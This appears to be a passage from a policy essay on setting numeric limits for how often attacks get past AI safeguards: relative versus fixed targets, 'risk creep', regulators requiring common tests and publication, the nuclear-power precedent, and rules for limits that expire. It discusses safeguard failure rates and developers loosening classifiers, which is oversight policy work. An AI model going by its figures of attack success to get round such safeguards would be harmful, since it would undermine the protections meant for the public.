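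The main drawback of a relative target is that the danger can grow while the safeguards stay the same. If a new model gives each attacker four times as much help and its safeguards fail as often as the old model's, expected harm rises fourfold. Safeguards can also weaken gradually if each year's results are compared only with the previous year's. A developer that allows attack success to rise by up to a fifth each year could let through twice as many attacks after four years. The Frontier Model Forum warns of similar "risk creep" when each developer considers only the small risk its own model adds. A relative target should therefore refer to one fixed system and become stricter when models become more dangerous.

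A regulator could require every developer to run a common set of tests and publish the results before deciding which results are good enough. This would give the regulator some of the data it lacks and would not require agreement about acceptable risk. Publication alone can also influence a company. Karnofsky has often heard colleagues at Anthropic object to weakening the classifiers on the grounds that they would have to explain the change in their next safeguards report.

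SaferAI cites nuclear power as a precedent. Early estimates of accident risk were poor, but producing them pushed experts to publish their methods, hear criticism and improve. American officials published their first comprehensive study of reactor risk in 1975, eleven years before the regulator adopted numeric safety goals. AI developers release new models every few months, so an eleven-year wait would be far too long. Reporting rules should include a date by which the regulator must either set a limit or explain why it can't. They should also require common tests, because developers would otherwise publish the results that flattered them.

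A provisional numeric limit that expires after a year addresses much of the concern that models and attackers change. It can also start from what developers have already achieved, which fits Karnofsky's advice to set ambitious but achievable goals. Collman and colleagues want a framework to specify a process for producing the numbers, but they do not insist that it contain them, since it may be best for companies to update them continually.

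The rule for what happens when a limit expires matters as much as the number. If the limit disappears, a developer that expects to miss it only has to wait. A better rule would keep the old limit in force until the developer publishes a new one, with an explanation of any loosening and an outside reviewer's comments. If attackers improved and the developer could no longer meet the old limit, it would have to say so and restrict the model while it repaired the safeguards.
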